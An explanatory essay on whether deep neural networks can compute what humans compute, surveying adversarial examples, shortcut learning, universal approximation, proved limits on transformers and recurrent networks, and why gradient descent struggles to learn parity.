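# Can deep neural networks compute what humans compute, and what do the failures of particular architectures show?

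## What would it mean for neural networks as a class to compute what humans compute?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. A deep neural network arranges those units in many successive layers. Such networks now recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages, write programs and play board games, often as well as people or better. They also make mistakes that no person would make, and psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the mistakes show. People commonly argue from the failure of one network to a limit on all of them. For example, they conclude that neural networks cannot see as humans do because a trusted classifier gave an absurd answer for an image that no human would misjudge.

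In the best-known case, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and changed the pixels so slightly that a viewer could hardly tell. AlexNet then labelled one altered picture after another "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues attributed these "intrinsic blind spots" to networks that learn by one particular method, not to every possible network. Others have drawn wider conclusions from odd machine errors. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, quotes researchers who inferred "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". In *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), Doerig, Sommers and colleagues reject the bluntest version of the argument, that experiment has falsified networks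 as models of vision because adversarial attacks fool networks but not humans.

Whether that step is sound depends on what "neural networks" covers and on what "cannot" means.

### What a network is and how it learns

Each unit in a network does a simple calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, as the review *Deep learning for computational biology* describes. One popular function, the rectified linear unit, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Suppose a unit that uses this function receives 0.5 and 0.2 and has weights of 2 and −3. The sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the unit passes on 0.4. If the second input rises to 0.5, the sum falls to −0.5 and the unit passes on zero.

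A layer is a set of such units side by side, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces one number per label, which a final step converts into probabilities. Recognition depends on the whole pattern of connections and weights rather than on any single unit. ResNet-50, a popular image network, has over 23 million adjustable parameters, including its weights.

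A network's weights are usually set by gradient descent, which Rothschild (2026) explains in plain terms in *The New Associationism*. The weights start at values that make the network useless. A loss function measures how far each output is from the correct one. If a network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.60 for a photograph of a cat, the standard loss for classifiers (cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability) is about 0.51. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and the training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the probability of "cat" rises to 0.65, the loss falls to 0.43. Repeating this step very many times produces a working classifier. Language models learn in much the same way, with a missing piece of text in place of the human label.

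So four separate choices shape what a network ends up computing, and any of them can cause a failure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give examples of each:

- The architecture, or fixed wiring, makes some patterns easy to learn and others hard. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every position in an image, which makes it harder for the network to rely on where an object lies.
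- The training data may contain misleading regularities. If nearly every cow in the photographs stands on grass, grass predicts "cow", and the classifier fails on a cow at the beach.
- The objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, may stop rewarding improvement too early. Cross-entropy encourages a network to settle for a simple predictor once it has found one.
- The learning procedure has leanings of its own. Gradient descent tends towards simple functions, and larger steps strengthen its preference for simple patterns common to many examples.

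An architecture alone is therefore not a working network. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* compared 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify the same photographs. It also compared nine trained networks that shared one architecture, ResNet-50, but had learned different tasks, from naming objects to solving jigsaw puzzles. The model class is far larger than either group and includes every network that anyone could build from layers of trainable units, whatever the wiring, size or training. The AlexNet in the ostrich example is one trained network in this class.

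### Three things that "can" might mean

Someone who says that neural networks can compute what humans compute may be making any of three claims. The weakest, about representation, is that some network in the class, with some setting of its weights, gives the right output for every relevant input. A stronger claim, about learning, is that people could find such a network by training, with a practical amount of data and time. The strongest is that the networks now in use have already learned the task.

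If a network in use has learned a task, then training can produce a network that does the task, and so such a network exists. But one could exist even if training cannot produce it, and training might be able to produce one even if no network in use has learned the task. In theory, networks that can grow without limit can approximate practically any function, a property called universal approximation, but we cannot infer from this alone what a given training run will find.

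Geirhos and colleagues built a small example in which not all of the claims hold. They drew 4,000 images, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars always lay in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the other two. They trained a fully connected network, in which each unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, on these images. It had three layers of 1,024 units and reached 100% accuracy in training. When they tested it on new images in which either shape could lie anywhere, it scored 51.0%, which is about chance. The network had learned to distinguish the shapes by their position rather than their appearance. A convolutional network trained on the same images scored 100% on both sets.

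The convolutional network's score shows that the class contains a network that sorts these shapes correctly wherever they lie. A convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected one in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, so a wide enough fully connected network could contain an exact copy of the successful network. Fully connected networks can therefore represent a solution, but the one tested here had not learned it. Nothing in its training images favoured shape over position, because either feature separated stars from moons perfectly.

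Some of these failures, though, may not be specific to one architecture or dataset. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports experiments on artificial datasets with two features, one that predicted the label better and one that was easier for a network to pick up. It concludes that a propensity to learn shortcuts is a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures. If that is right, the problem extends well beyond a single trained network, but it is still a problem with what training tends to find and doesn't settle what networks can represent.

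### The same answers or the same procedure

The convolutional network could have earned its perfect score by counting white pixels instead of recognising shapes, because the moons in these images are smaller than the stars. Moving the shapes around the canvas doesn't reveal whether the network uses this rule, but varying their size would. Geirhos and colleagues recall a similar case in which laboratory rats seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, but were in fact smelling the paint.

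"Computing what humans compute" can therefore mean giving the answers that humans give, or reaching them in the way that humans do. Doerig and colleagues hold that a network meant to model the brain must match human processing at other levels too, down to neural activity. But requiring a human procedure is too strict if the question is only whether networks have an ability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare two imaginary systems that add numbers. One looks up sums in a memorised table and fails on new ones. The other has learned a general method of addition, though not the one that people use. They count only the second as competent at addition, despite its unfamiliar method. That seems right as long as the tests go well beyond the training examples, because the two systems would be indistinguishable on familiar sums.

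Human performance is not a fixed standard either, because people disagree with one another. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements of this disagreement. When people judge which of two distorted image patches looks more like an original, their consistency is 83%, so a network that scored 83% would agree with people about as well as their disagreement allows. On altered photographs, the agreement between two people's errors is about 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Average scores also depend on who takes the test and under what conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured human performance on a set of abstract visual puzzles, describes its averages as what a paid internet worker will typically do at a given rate of pay, and notes that other incentives, tighter time limits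 or a broader sample might have changed the figures.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. In Firestone's examples, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with three nested clauses knows the grammar but has run short of memory. The same distinction can apply to machines. Language models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that such a model receives the word as a few multi-letter chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters. The paper likens the failure to a limit of perception, which does not support a strong conclusion about reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single test, passed or failed, does not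 settle whether a model has a capacity.

The distinction between competence and performance can also hide a double standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) borrows the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring other systems against an inflated picture of human competence, so that a model's mistakes are treated as ignorance while a person's are disregarded. But comparing networks with actual human behaviour may not excuse their failures. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) examines a network that Lake and Baroni had trained to combine familiar elements in new ways, and finds that it fails to do so systematically. One possible reply is that networks need only be as systematic as people are in practice. The paper responds that the failures occurred in the version of the network meant to represent idealised competence, without human quirks. Anyone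 who compares a network with humans has to decide beforehand whether the standard is what people do or what they could do under ideal conditions.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

AlexNet and most other image classifiers are discriminative. Given an input x, such as an image, they estimate the probability of each label y, written p(y|x). A generative classifier starts from the other end, with a model of how inputs of each class look, p(x|y), and of how common each class is, p(y). Bayes' rule connects the two:

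p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the overall probability of the input, the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all the labels.

Suppose a clinic treats 80 dogs for every 20 cats, and 90% of the cats and 30% of the dogs have pointed ears. The generative calculation for an animal with pointed ears gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "cat" and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "dog". The probability that the animal is a cat is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, so the classifier labels it a dog. A discriminative network trained on the clinic's records would arrive at the same 43% by learning what share of patients with pointed ears are cats, without having to store how common pointed ears are among cats.

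The difference shows when an input is unusual. Suppose that the model of cats gives scaly skin a probability of 0.0002 and the model of dogs gives it 0.0001. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.00004 and 0.00008, so the classifier labels the animal a dog with a probability of 67%. A discriminative network could output only the same 67%, whereas the generative model also provides p(x), which is 0.00012 here, compared with 0.42 for the pointed ears. This low value indicates that the animal resembles neither class.

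That extra information is one reason to hope that generative networks avoid the blind spots of ordinary classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues give another. Discriminative training can settle on any feature that separates the classes, which is why a classifier can label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant". A good model of how whole elephants look would have to capture their shape too. Good models of whole images were scarce for a long time. The dominant kind today is the diffusion model, which learns by gradient descent to predict the noise added to an image and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step.

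Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) explain in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* that the distinction between generative and discriminative models concerns the objective, not the wiring. To classify with a generative model, a system must invert it, for instance by trying candidate labels and keeping the one under which the image is most probable. This usually takes repeated computation, but a network whose signals run only forwards could in principle do the same inference. A network with a discriminative objective may also pick up part of the structure that a generative objective is meant to capture. Chang Ortega and colleagues train the same wiring on the same data with different mixtures of the two objectives, so that any change in behaviour comes from the objective. The mixtures are possible because the log joint probability, log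 p(x, y), is the sum of a discriminative part, log p(y|x), and a generative part, log p(x).

### One pass or many

AlexNet classifies an image in one pass from first layer to last. Many current systems run a network repeatedly, and whether the same weights produce a correct answer can then depend on how much computation the system is allowed. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental language model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat its internal steps before it answers. In one test sentence, someone who put glow sticks in mason jars "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favours "jars" after a few steps, but after more steps it favours the correct answer, "glow sticks".

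A chain of thought has a similar effect: the model writes out intermediate text and uses it as input for what follows. Outside tools add further abilities. Language models did badly on letter puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles require counting along the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. When a model succeeds with Python, the success is partly due to the tool, just as a person's success at long division is partly due to having paper. A fair comparison therefore depends on what the person may use. A single pass through the network is the natural match for a human glance, while a person with an hour and a notepad should be compared with a network that can also run for longer and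 keep notes.

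## Which functions can networks represent, and which limits are proved?

The strongest evidence that neural networks cannot do a task would be a proof that no combination of architecture and weights gives the right outputs. Mathematicians were working on such questions long before anyone could train a large network. Their results include universal approximation theorems, which concern neural networks as a class, and proofs that some architectures cannot represent certain very simple functions, whatever their weights.

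### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved the universal approximation theorem. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, a layer of units between the inputs and the output. Such a network computes

g(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the list of inputs, N is the number of hidden units and σ is their nonlinear function. The weights w and v are adjustable, and so are the biases b, which are constants that the units add to their weighted sums. Take any continuous function f (roughly, one whose value never jumps), any closed and bounded region of inputs, and any margin of error, however small. If the hidden layer is wide enough, some choice of weights and biases keeps g(x) within that margin of f(x) throughout the region. The 1989 proofs used S-shaped functions for σ, and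 later proofs also cover the rectified linear unit.

A small case shows how this works. Let r(z) be the rectified linear function. Four hidden units can approximate x² between 0 and 1:

g(x) = 0.25 r(x) + 0.5 r(x − 0.25) + 0.5 r(x − 0.5) + 0.5 r(x − 0.75)

Each unit switches on at one point and bends the line upwards there. Together, the units produce four connected straight segments that touch the curve at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and stay within about 0.016 of it. Ten evenly spaced units reduce the largest error to 0.0025.

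Outside the region, the same network makes large errors. At x = 2 it outputs 2.75 instead of 4, at x = 10 it outputs 16.75 instead of 100, and for every negative number it outputs zero. These errors are consistent with the theorem, which covers only the region chosen at the start.

The theorem also doesn't put any practical limit on the number of units. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. A network with a separate hidden unit for each image could classify them in any way, but it would be too large to build. The theorem has no bearing on learning either, and the weights above came from algebra rather than gradient descent.

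### XOR

The standard example of something a network cannot represent is "exclusive or", or XOR. This function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Consider a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and outputs 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
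- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

The two middle conditions add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but the first and last add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no weights work, regardless of the amount of data or training. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits like this famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. The first, h₁, outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 0.5, which means at least one input is 1. The second, h₂, outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.5, which means both are. The output unit outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ is greater than 0.5.

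| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proof about the single unit is still correct, but it applies only when there is one weighted sum between the inputs and the answer, so it doesn't cover networks with a hidden layer. A limit proved for one architecture therefore may not hold for neural networks in general.

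The hidden units in this example work as logic gates, one for OR and one for AND. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, extend the idea to almost any circuit, meaning a fixed arrangement of elementary operations. They replace each gate with a small network of rectified linear units. An AND gate becomes r(x + y − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. On a digital computer, the network matches the circuit exactly, and the number of units grows with the number of gates. In a network that finds shortest paths, the number of units grows as the cube of the graph's size.

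Kratsios and colleagues conclude that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". This is right for any task that a finite circuit can do, but it describes what networks could do if perfectly trained. If the best circuit for a task is impossibly large, their method also gives an impossibly large network.

### Recurrent networks and Turing machines

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, but many human tasks, such as following a story, have no set length. A recurrent network can handle inputs of any length because it feeds the outputs of its units back in at the next step and reuses the same weights. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can be Turing-complete, meaning that it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

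A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, so a network that simulates one must be able to store an unlimited number of symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag stored them in the values of single units. To add a 0, the network divides the unit's current value by 4 and adds 1/4. To add a 1, it divides by 4 and adds 3/4. The latest symbol is a 1 if the value is above one half, and the network can remove that symbol by reversing the calculation. Two such units, one for each side of the machine's current position, act as the tape.

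Each stored symbol takes two binary digits, so 1,000 symbols need 2,000 digits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for about 12 symbols. The theorem therefore requires unlimited precision and time. With fixed precision, a recurrent network has finitely many states, so it cannot simulate every Turing machine. Physical computers also have limited memory, but they can gain more by adding disks, whereas this network would need ever more precise numbers.

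Similar results exist for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. But Merrill and Sabharwal (*The Parallelism Tradeoff*, 2022) point out that these results assume infinite precision and arbitrarily powerful components. Under more realistic assumptions, they reach a very different conclusion.

### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, the model uses an operation called attention to compute, for each position in the text, a weighted average of information from other positions, and then processes each result separately. It does this for all positions at the same time, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers and does not grow with the length of the text.

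Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in a single pass, can solve only problems in the class TC0 if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. TC0 consists of the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate in a threshold circuit counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do the arithmetic in each transformer layer, so a circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic for a fixed number of layers.

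*Let Me Think!* (2025) uses a later theorem by David Chiang that TC0 functions can also approximate transformers with standard attention very closely. The limit therefore probably doesn't result from how Merrill and Sabharwal rounded numbers.

Researchers usually show that a task lies outside TC0 by proving that it is among the hardest in some larger class. If TC0 contained the task, it would contain that whole class.

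| Task | Outside TC0 if |
|---|---|
| Simulating any finite-state machine, which updates one of a fixed set of states with each symbol it reads | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether a route along one-way links connects two points | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Solving systems of linear equations exactly | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula | TC0 ≠ NP |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. NC1 and NL are classes inside P. Most complexity theorists believe all four inequalities, but they are conjectures. A proof that P and NP differ would establish the last one, but P versus NP was still open in December 2026, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the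 Crown* (2026).

So the limit on transformers is less secure than the one on XOR, whose proof needed no conjecture. It is also weaker in practice, because it concerns exact answers on inputs of unbounded length, and a particular transformer may solve every case it is ever given. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their result does not cover a model that takes its own output as further input.

They also speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will face similar limits. If so, the limits apply to many other designs, but not to all deep networks. A recurrent network can simulate a finite-state machine with ordinary precision because it can update its state after each symbol.

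### Chain of thought and extra layers

Suppose someone repeatedly shuffles five cups, and a model has to report their final order from a list of the moves. A person can work out the new order after each move. A transformer that answers at once has to process the whole list in a fixed number of layers. If it writes a chain of thought, it can write down the new order after each move, so each step requires only the previous order and the next move.

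Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it writes in its chain of thought. A transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if that number grows in proportion to the input's length. It can decide whether a route connects two points if the number grows as the square of the length. If the number can grow as any power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

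These constructions use slightly idealised transformers. For example, they divide all their attention equally among the positions with the highest score. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that the longest chains would probably take too much computation to be practical. Even so, if TC0 ≠ NC1, the same architecture can compute more when allowed to write intermediate steps before answering.

Another remedy is to add layers. Any two successive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so one round of computation can reduce 1,000 moves to 500, the next can reduce those to 250, and ten rounds are enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can use this method. To simulate a finite-state machine on n symbols, 4 log₂ n + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded up. Thus 32 layers are enough for up to 64 moves, and 80 layers for up to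 262,144. Shallower transformers might also handle these lengths, because the proof doesn't show that this many layers are necessary.

The method for finding routes is similar. The network first records which points have a direct link. In each round, it then finds pairs of points connected through a third, which doubles the length of the longest route it can detect. In theory, 32 layers can handle 128 points, and 80 layers can handle more than two billion. But the construction requires n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph of n points. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for two billion, so input length would become a problem long before the number of layers did.

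Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether real transformers benefit from depth in this way. They trained models on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects and measured how many shuffles each model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. According to the lines they fitted to the results, going from 6 to 24 layers raises this number from about 23 to about 310, while making a six-layer model eight times wider raises it only from about 9 to about 30. They fitted the lines to only seven depths and four widths, using the best of several runs for each, but the pattern agrees with the theory. They proved that widening a transformer without adding layers leaves it inside TC0, as long as the width grows no faster than a power of the input's length.

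A network whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length probably can't solve the hardest problems in P, such as deciding whether a system of linear equations has a nonnegative solution. A network can solve these problems if it is allowed a long enough chain of thought.

### Parity

Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs, giving 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Unlike the order of the cups, it depends only on a count, so it lies in TC0. A network with one hidden layer can compute it for n inputs with n threshold units, where unit hₖ outputs 1 if at least k inputs are 1. The output unit computes h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + …, which is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one.

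Parity is nevertheless difficult for transformers. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Michael Hahn proved two results that are easy to confuse. The first is about hard attention, in which each attention unit takes information only from the single highest-scoring position. A fixed-size transformer with hard attention cannot compute parity for inputs of every length, whatever its weights.

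The other result concerns ordinary attention, which averages over many positions. If one bit out of n changes, an even average over them changes by only 1/n. Hahn proved that, under certain conditions, the effect on the network's output also shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But changing one bit always reverses the correct answer, so as the input grows, the outputs for odd and even counts move closer together and the network's confidence falls towards 50%.

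This does not prove that the transformer gives wrong answers. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly for every input length. Its output always falls on the right side of the dividing line, but the margin shrinks as the input gets longer. They then showed that adding layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network, can make the margin arbitrarily large.

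Weights that compute parity exist for ordinary attention but not for hard attention. Without normalisation, however, the ordinary-attention solution is fragile. In 16-bit arithmetic, numbers just above one half are about 0.0005 apart, so for inputs longer than about 2,000 bits, rounding can erase the effect of changing one bit. Such a network could fail a test even though its architecture can represent the function. Separately, training has trouble finding solutions to parity.

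### Every recurrent network of three units

Theorems about very long inputs are little help in understanding how small networks differ. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, surveyed every wiring of a three-unit network. The units can have six one-way connections between them, each present or absent, which gives 64 wirings. Three input bits set the units' starting values, the network updates itself three times, and an output unit reads the result. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions to learn.

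Talpir and Schneidman trained every network on every function, with up to ten random starts each. They trained on all eight inputs and counted a run as successful if the network got all eight right, so a network could succeed by memorising the answers. A small group of networks learned many functions, while most learned almost none. Many unsuccessful networks still gave the right answer for most inputs.

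Much of this pattern follows from the wiring alone. No unit connects to itself, so a unit's input bit is lost at the first update unless it passes to another unit. In 37 of the 64 wirings, at least one unit has no outgoing connection, so the network can compute at most the 16 functions that ignore that unit's bit. In 25 of those 37, the connections form no loops, so a signal can travel along at most two connections. After three updates, nothing of the input is left, and the network gives the same answer for every input.

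For the other wirings, a failure might be due to training. Talpir and Schneidman found that networks did best with three to five updates and worse with ten or twenty. They suspect the decline may come from gradient descent, which can struggle with many steps.

Networks with loops of two or three units did especially well, perhaps because loops act as a short-term memory. This advantage depends partly on the rule against units connecting to themselves. When Talpir and Schneidman allowed such connections, performance improved.

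Talpir and Schneidman also tested larger networks on random functions, with one input bit for each unit. Fully connected networks of four units learned essentially every function, those of five learned only a small fraction, and from six upwards performance collapsed. The collapse is less surprising given that six bits allow 2⁶⁴ different functions, and that most functions require circuits whose size grows exponentially with the number of bits. As with XOR, adding hidden units, which receive no input directly, made up for much of what the smaller networks could not do. Even sparsely connected networks with ten input bits became much more accurate.

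### Is what people do computable?

To conclude from these theorems that some network could do what a person does, one must also assume that what people compute is a computable function of finite size, meaning that a finite step-by-step procedure could produce the same responses.

A person lives for a limited time and can tell apart only a limited number of sights and sounds, so a network could in principle store an enormous table listing a response to every possible history of them. Such a network would be as useless as the one with a unit for every image. A useful network would need a procedure of manageable size, and the best reason to think one exists is that the brain uses only about 86 billion neurons. If a computer could simulate the relevant workings of those neurons, the circuit construction would turn the simulation into a network of comparable size. This argument holds even though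 people sometimes answer the same question differently, because Kratsios and colleagues show that networks can also emulate circuits with random inputs.

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, argued that no computer could reproduce everything the mind does. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent system of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a machine could apply, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true. Since this holds for any such system, they concluded that no machine can match the mathematician. Penrose proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate.

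The main reply, from Hilary Putnam and others, is that the mathematician knows less than this. Gödel's reasoning shows that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much itself. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Nobody has shown that people could know this about a system complicated enough to describe their own reasoning. Even experts make mistakes about simpler systems. Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic on axioms that seemed sound to him until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas's argument leaves open the possibility that people are machines but cannot find out which ones. That seems right, so Lucas's argument does not refute the premise, though the premise remains unproved.

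Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, objects instead that universal approximation "addresses the wrong level of abstraction", because networks are static approximators that cannot reorganise themselves as real intelligence requires. This may bear on whether a network understands what it is doing, but it doesn't identify any function from inputs to outputs that people compute and networks cannot.

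## If a suitable network exists, can training find it?

To prove that networks can compute parity, mathematicians chose the weights themselves, knowing what each unit had to do. A training algorithm has to find the weights from examples, and it can fail even when the examples contain all the information it needs.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, translates well-known doubts about language models into the terms of computer science and finds that surprisingly many are claims about learnability, meaning whether training can find a suitable network. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that human-level AI needs an internal model of how the world works. Large enough networks can in principle represent such a model, so Guerzhoy takes the open question to be whether they can learn one from text.

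### Parity over an unknown subset of bits

Suppose someone secretly picks some of the positions in a 30-bit string. They then label random 30-bit strings by whether the chosen positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. The learner sees labelled strings and has to predict the labels of new ones.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to compute the parity of a subset of its input bits. The network had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, more than enough to represent the parity of any subset. Accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits it was still at chance after a reasonable amount of training.

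The examples contained enough information to identify the subset. Each labelled string gives one equation about which bits belong to it, and 40 random strings are almost always enough to solve for all 30 unknowns, even by hand.

Gradient descent fails to learn parity because getting most of the subset right doesn't improve accuracy. The parity of bits 1 and 2 differs from the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 whenever bit 3 is 1, which is half the time. A network whose subset is wrong by one bit is therefore 50% accurate, the same as a network whose subset is completely wrong.

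The mathematics makes this precise. Write the correct label as h(x), equal to 1 or −1, and the network's output as p(x). If the loss is half the squared difference between them, its gradient with respect to the weights is

E[p(x) ∇p(x)] − E[h(x) ∇p(x)]

Here E is the average over all inputs, and ∇p(x) is the list of rates at which the output changes with each weight. Only the second term depends on the secret subset, through the correlation between h and each of those rates. For d bits there are 2ᵈ possible parities, and no two of them are correlated. A single function cannot correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another, because its squared correlations with them add up to no more than its own average square. So if the subset is random, the gradient varies from one subset to another by very little:

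variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

G² is an upper limit on the average squared size of ∇p(x). With 30 bits, the bound divides G² by more than a billion, so the gradient is practically the same whichever subset is correct. The argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so it also applies to deeper or wider networks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that if a method's gradients contain even a minute error, far smaller than a computer's rounding error, the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with d.

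This result comes close to a limit on the whole model class, but it applies only to a way of training, and it doesn't fully cover the stochastic gradient descent used in practice. That method estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the subset from the gradients on individual examples. Its sequel, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), proves that stochastic gradient descent can efficiently learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from samples, given suitable wiring and starting weights. However, the starting network effectively has the other algorithm built in, and nobody trains networks like that. The proof is mainly useful for showing that the difficulty lies in gradient descent from an ordinary starting point.

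More informative feedback also helps. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks several small images at once, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The label indicated whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. When the networks received only this label, training slowed as the researchers added images, until it made no progress in 20,000 steps. When the networks also received the direction of each slope, 2,500 steps were enough.

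Hidden parity is a weak example of something that people can learn and networks cannot, because people don't learn it from examples either. They solve it only if they already know some algebra.

### Why transformers avoid functions that depend on every bit

If the subset is fixed in advance as all the bits, the difficulty depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks learn this version easily and can handle longer strings than those they trained on. Transformers are hard to train on it, and those trained on short strings do not generalize to longer ones, even though Chiang and Cholak showed that suitable transformer weights exist.

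*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this with a measure called average sensitivity. It is the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. The majority function on 100 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, because flipping one bit changes the result only when the count is close. Parity on 100 bits has the maximum, 100.

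To compute parity on long inputs, a transformer has to use layer normalisation to magnify the tiny effect of each bit, which also magnifies any small error in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that, as a result, even a minute random change to the weights makes the outputs on long enough inputs about as wrong, on average, as if the network had answered 0 every time instead of 1 or −1. Only very small regions of the possible weights give good solutions, so gradient descent can easily miss them. Even if it gets close to one, a small remaining error ruins the answers on longer strings.

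They tested this by training transformers on four functions, using strings of 4 to 30 bits. The solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer. For the other three functions, including majority and the first bit, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. They also trained transformers on some of the inputs to random 10-bit functions and had them predict the outputs for the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, so the preference also affects what transformers predict for unseen inputs. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the account to the layers that process each position separately. These layers have to approximate a more sharply oscillating function when the answer depends jointly on more bits.

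Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorem has limits. It describes the loss landscape rather than the path training takes through it, it concerns very long inputs, and it covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Most language models let each position attend only to earlier text.

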